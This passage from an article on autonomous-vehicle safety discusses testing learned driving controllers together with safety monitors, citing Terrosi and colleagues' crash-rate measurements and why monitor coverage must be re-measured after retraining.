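Some training methods might strengthen the effect. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) penalises the learned controller during training whenever the safety controller takes over. This teaches the learned controller to avoid situations the safety controller detects, but not those it misses. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using a monitor's alerts in training would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

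### Testing the controller and monitor together

Engineers have a strong reason to test the controller and the monitor separately, because it can take a hundredth of the driving. Suppose they want to show that a vehicle crashes less than once per million kilometres. Testing the whole vehicle takes about 3 million kilometres without a crash, at 95 per cent confidence. Alternatively, they could drive 30,000 kilometres without a hazard, which shows that the controller causes fewer than one hazard per 10,000 kilometres. They could then stage about 300 hazards. If the monitor prevents a crash every time, its coverage is shown to be at least 99 per cent, so at most 1 per cent of hazards lead to a crash. Multiplying the two limits gives the same limit of one crash per million kilometres.

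The multiplication is valid only if the staged hazards resemble the ones that this controller causes, and they may no longer do so after retraining. For Terrosi and colleagues' car, multiplying C5's own crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent with C2 gives 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The measured rate was 0.174, so the estimate was 39 per cent too low.

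This limits Hobbs and colleagues' point that engineers need not recheck a monitor when they retrain the controller. The point holds for a proof that covers every command a controller could give, as long as the four premises are true. If engineers measured the monitor's coverage instead, they have to measure it again with the new controller. Even a proof doesn't show how often the new controller will drive into fog, follow too closely on a wet road, or trigger needless braking.

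Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the whole system again whenever the learned part changes. The same reasoning applies when the monitor changes, as in Hyundai's recall, which called for retuning the camera software. Replaying a fixed set of scenarios with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did, is a practical start, but engineers also need runs in which the monitor can brake at any time, with traffic behind the car.

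*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers three measures for such tests: the safety gained by adding the monitor, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost, meaning how much less the vehicle can do its job. In the lightest traffic Terrosi and colleagues tested, the safety gain fell from 0.38 crashes prevented per kilometre with C2 to 0.17 with C5, while the remaining hazard stayed at about 0.12. Results for the controller alone would have shown only the improvement from 0.50 to 0.29 crashes per kilometre.

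Between full tests, engineers could record how often each new version gets into each type of hazard and recalculate the sum of h_i(1 − c_i). This requires far less driving than a full test, and it would show a shift towards hazards that the monitor handles badly. It would not show types of hazard that nobody had listed or that the sensors failed to record.
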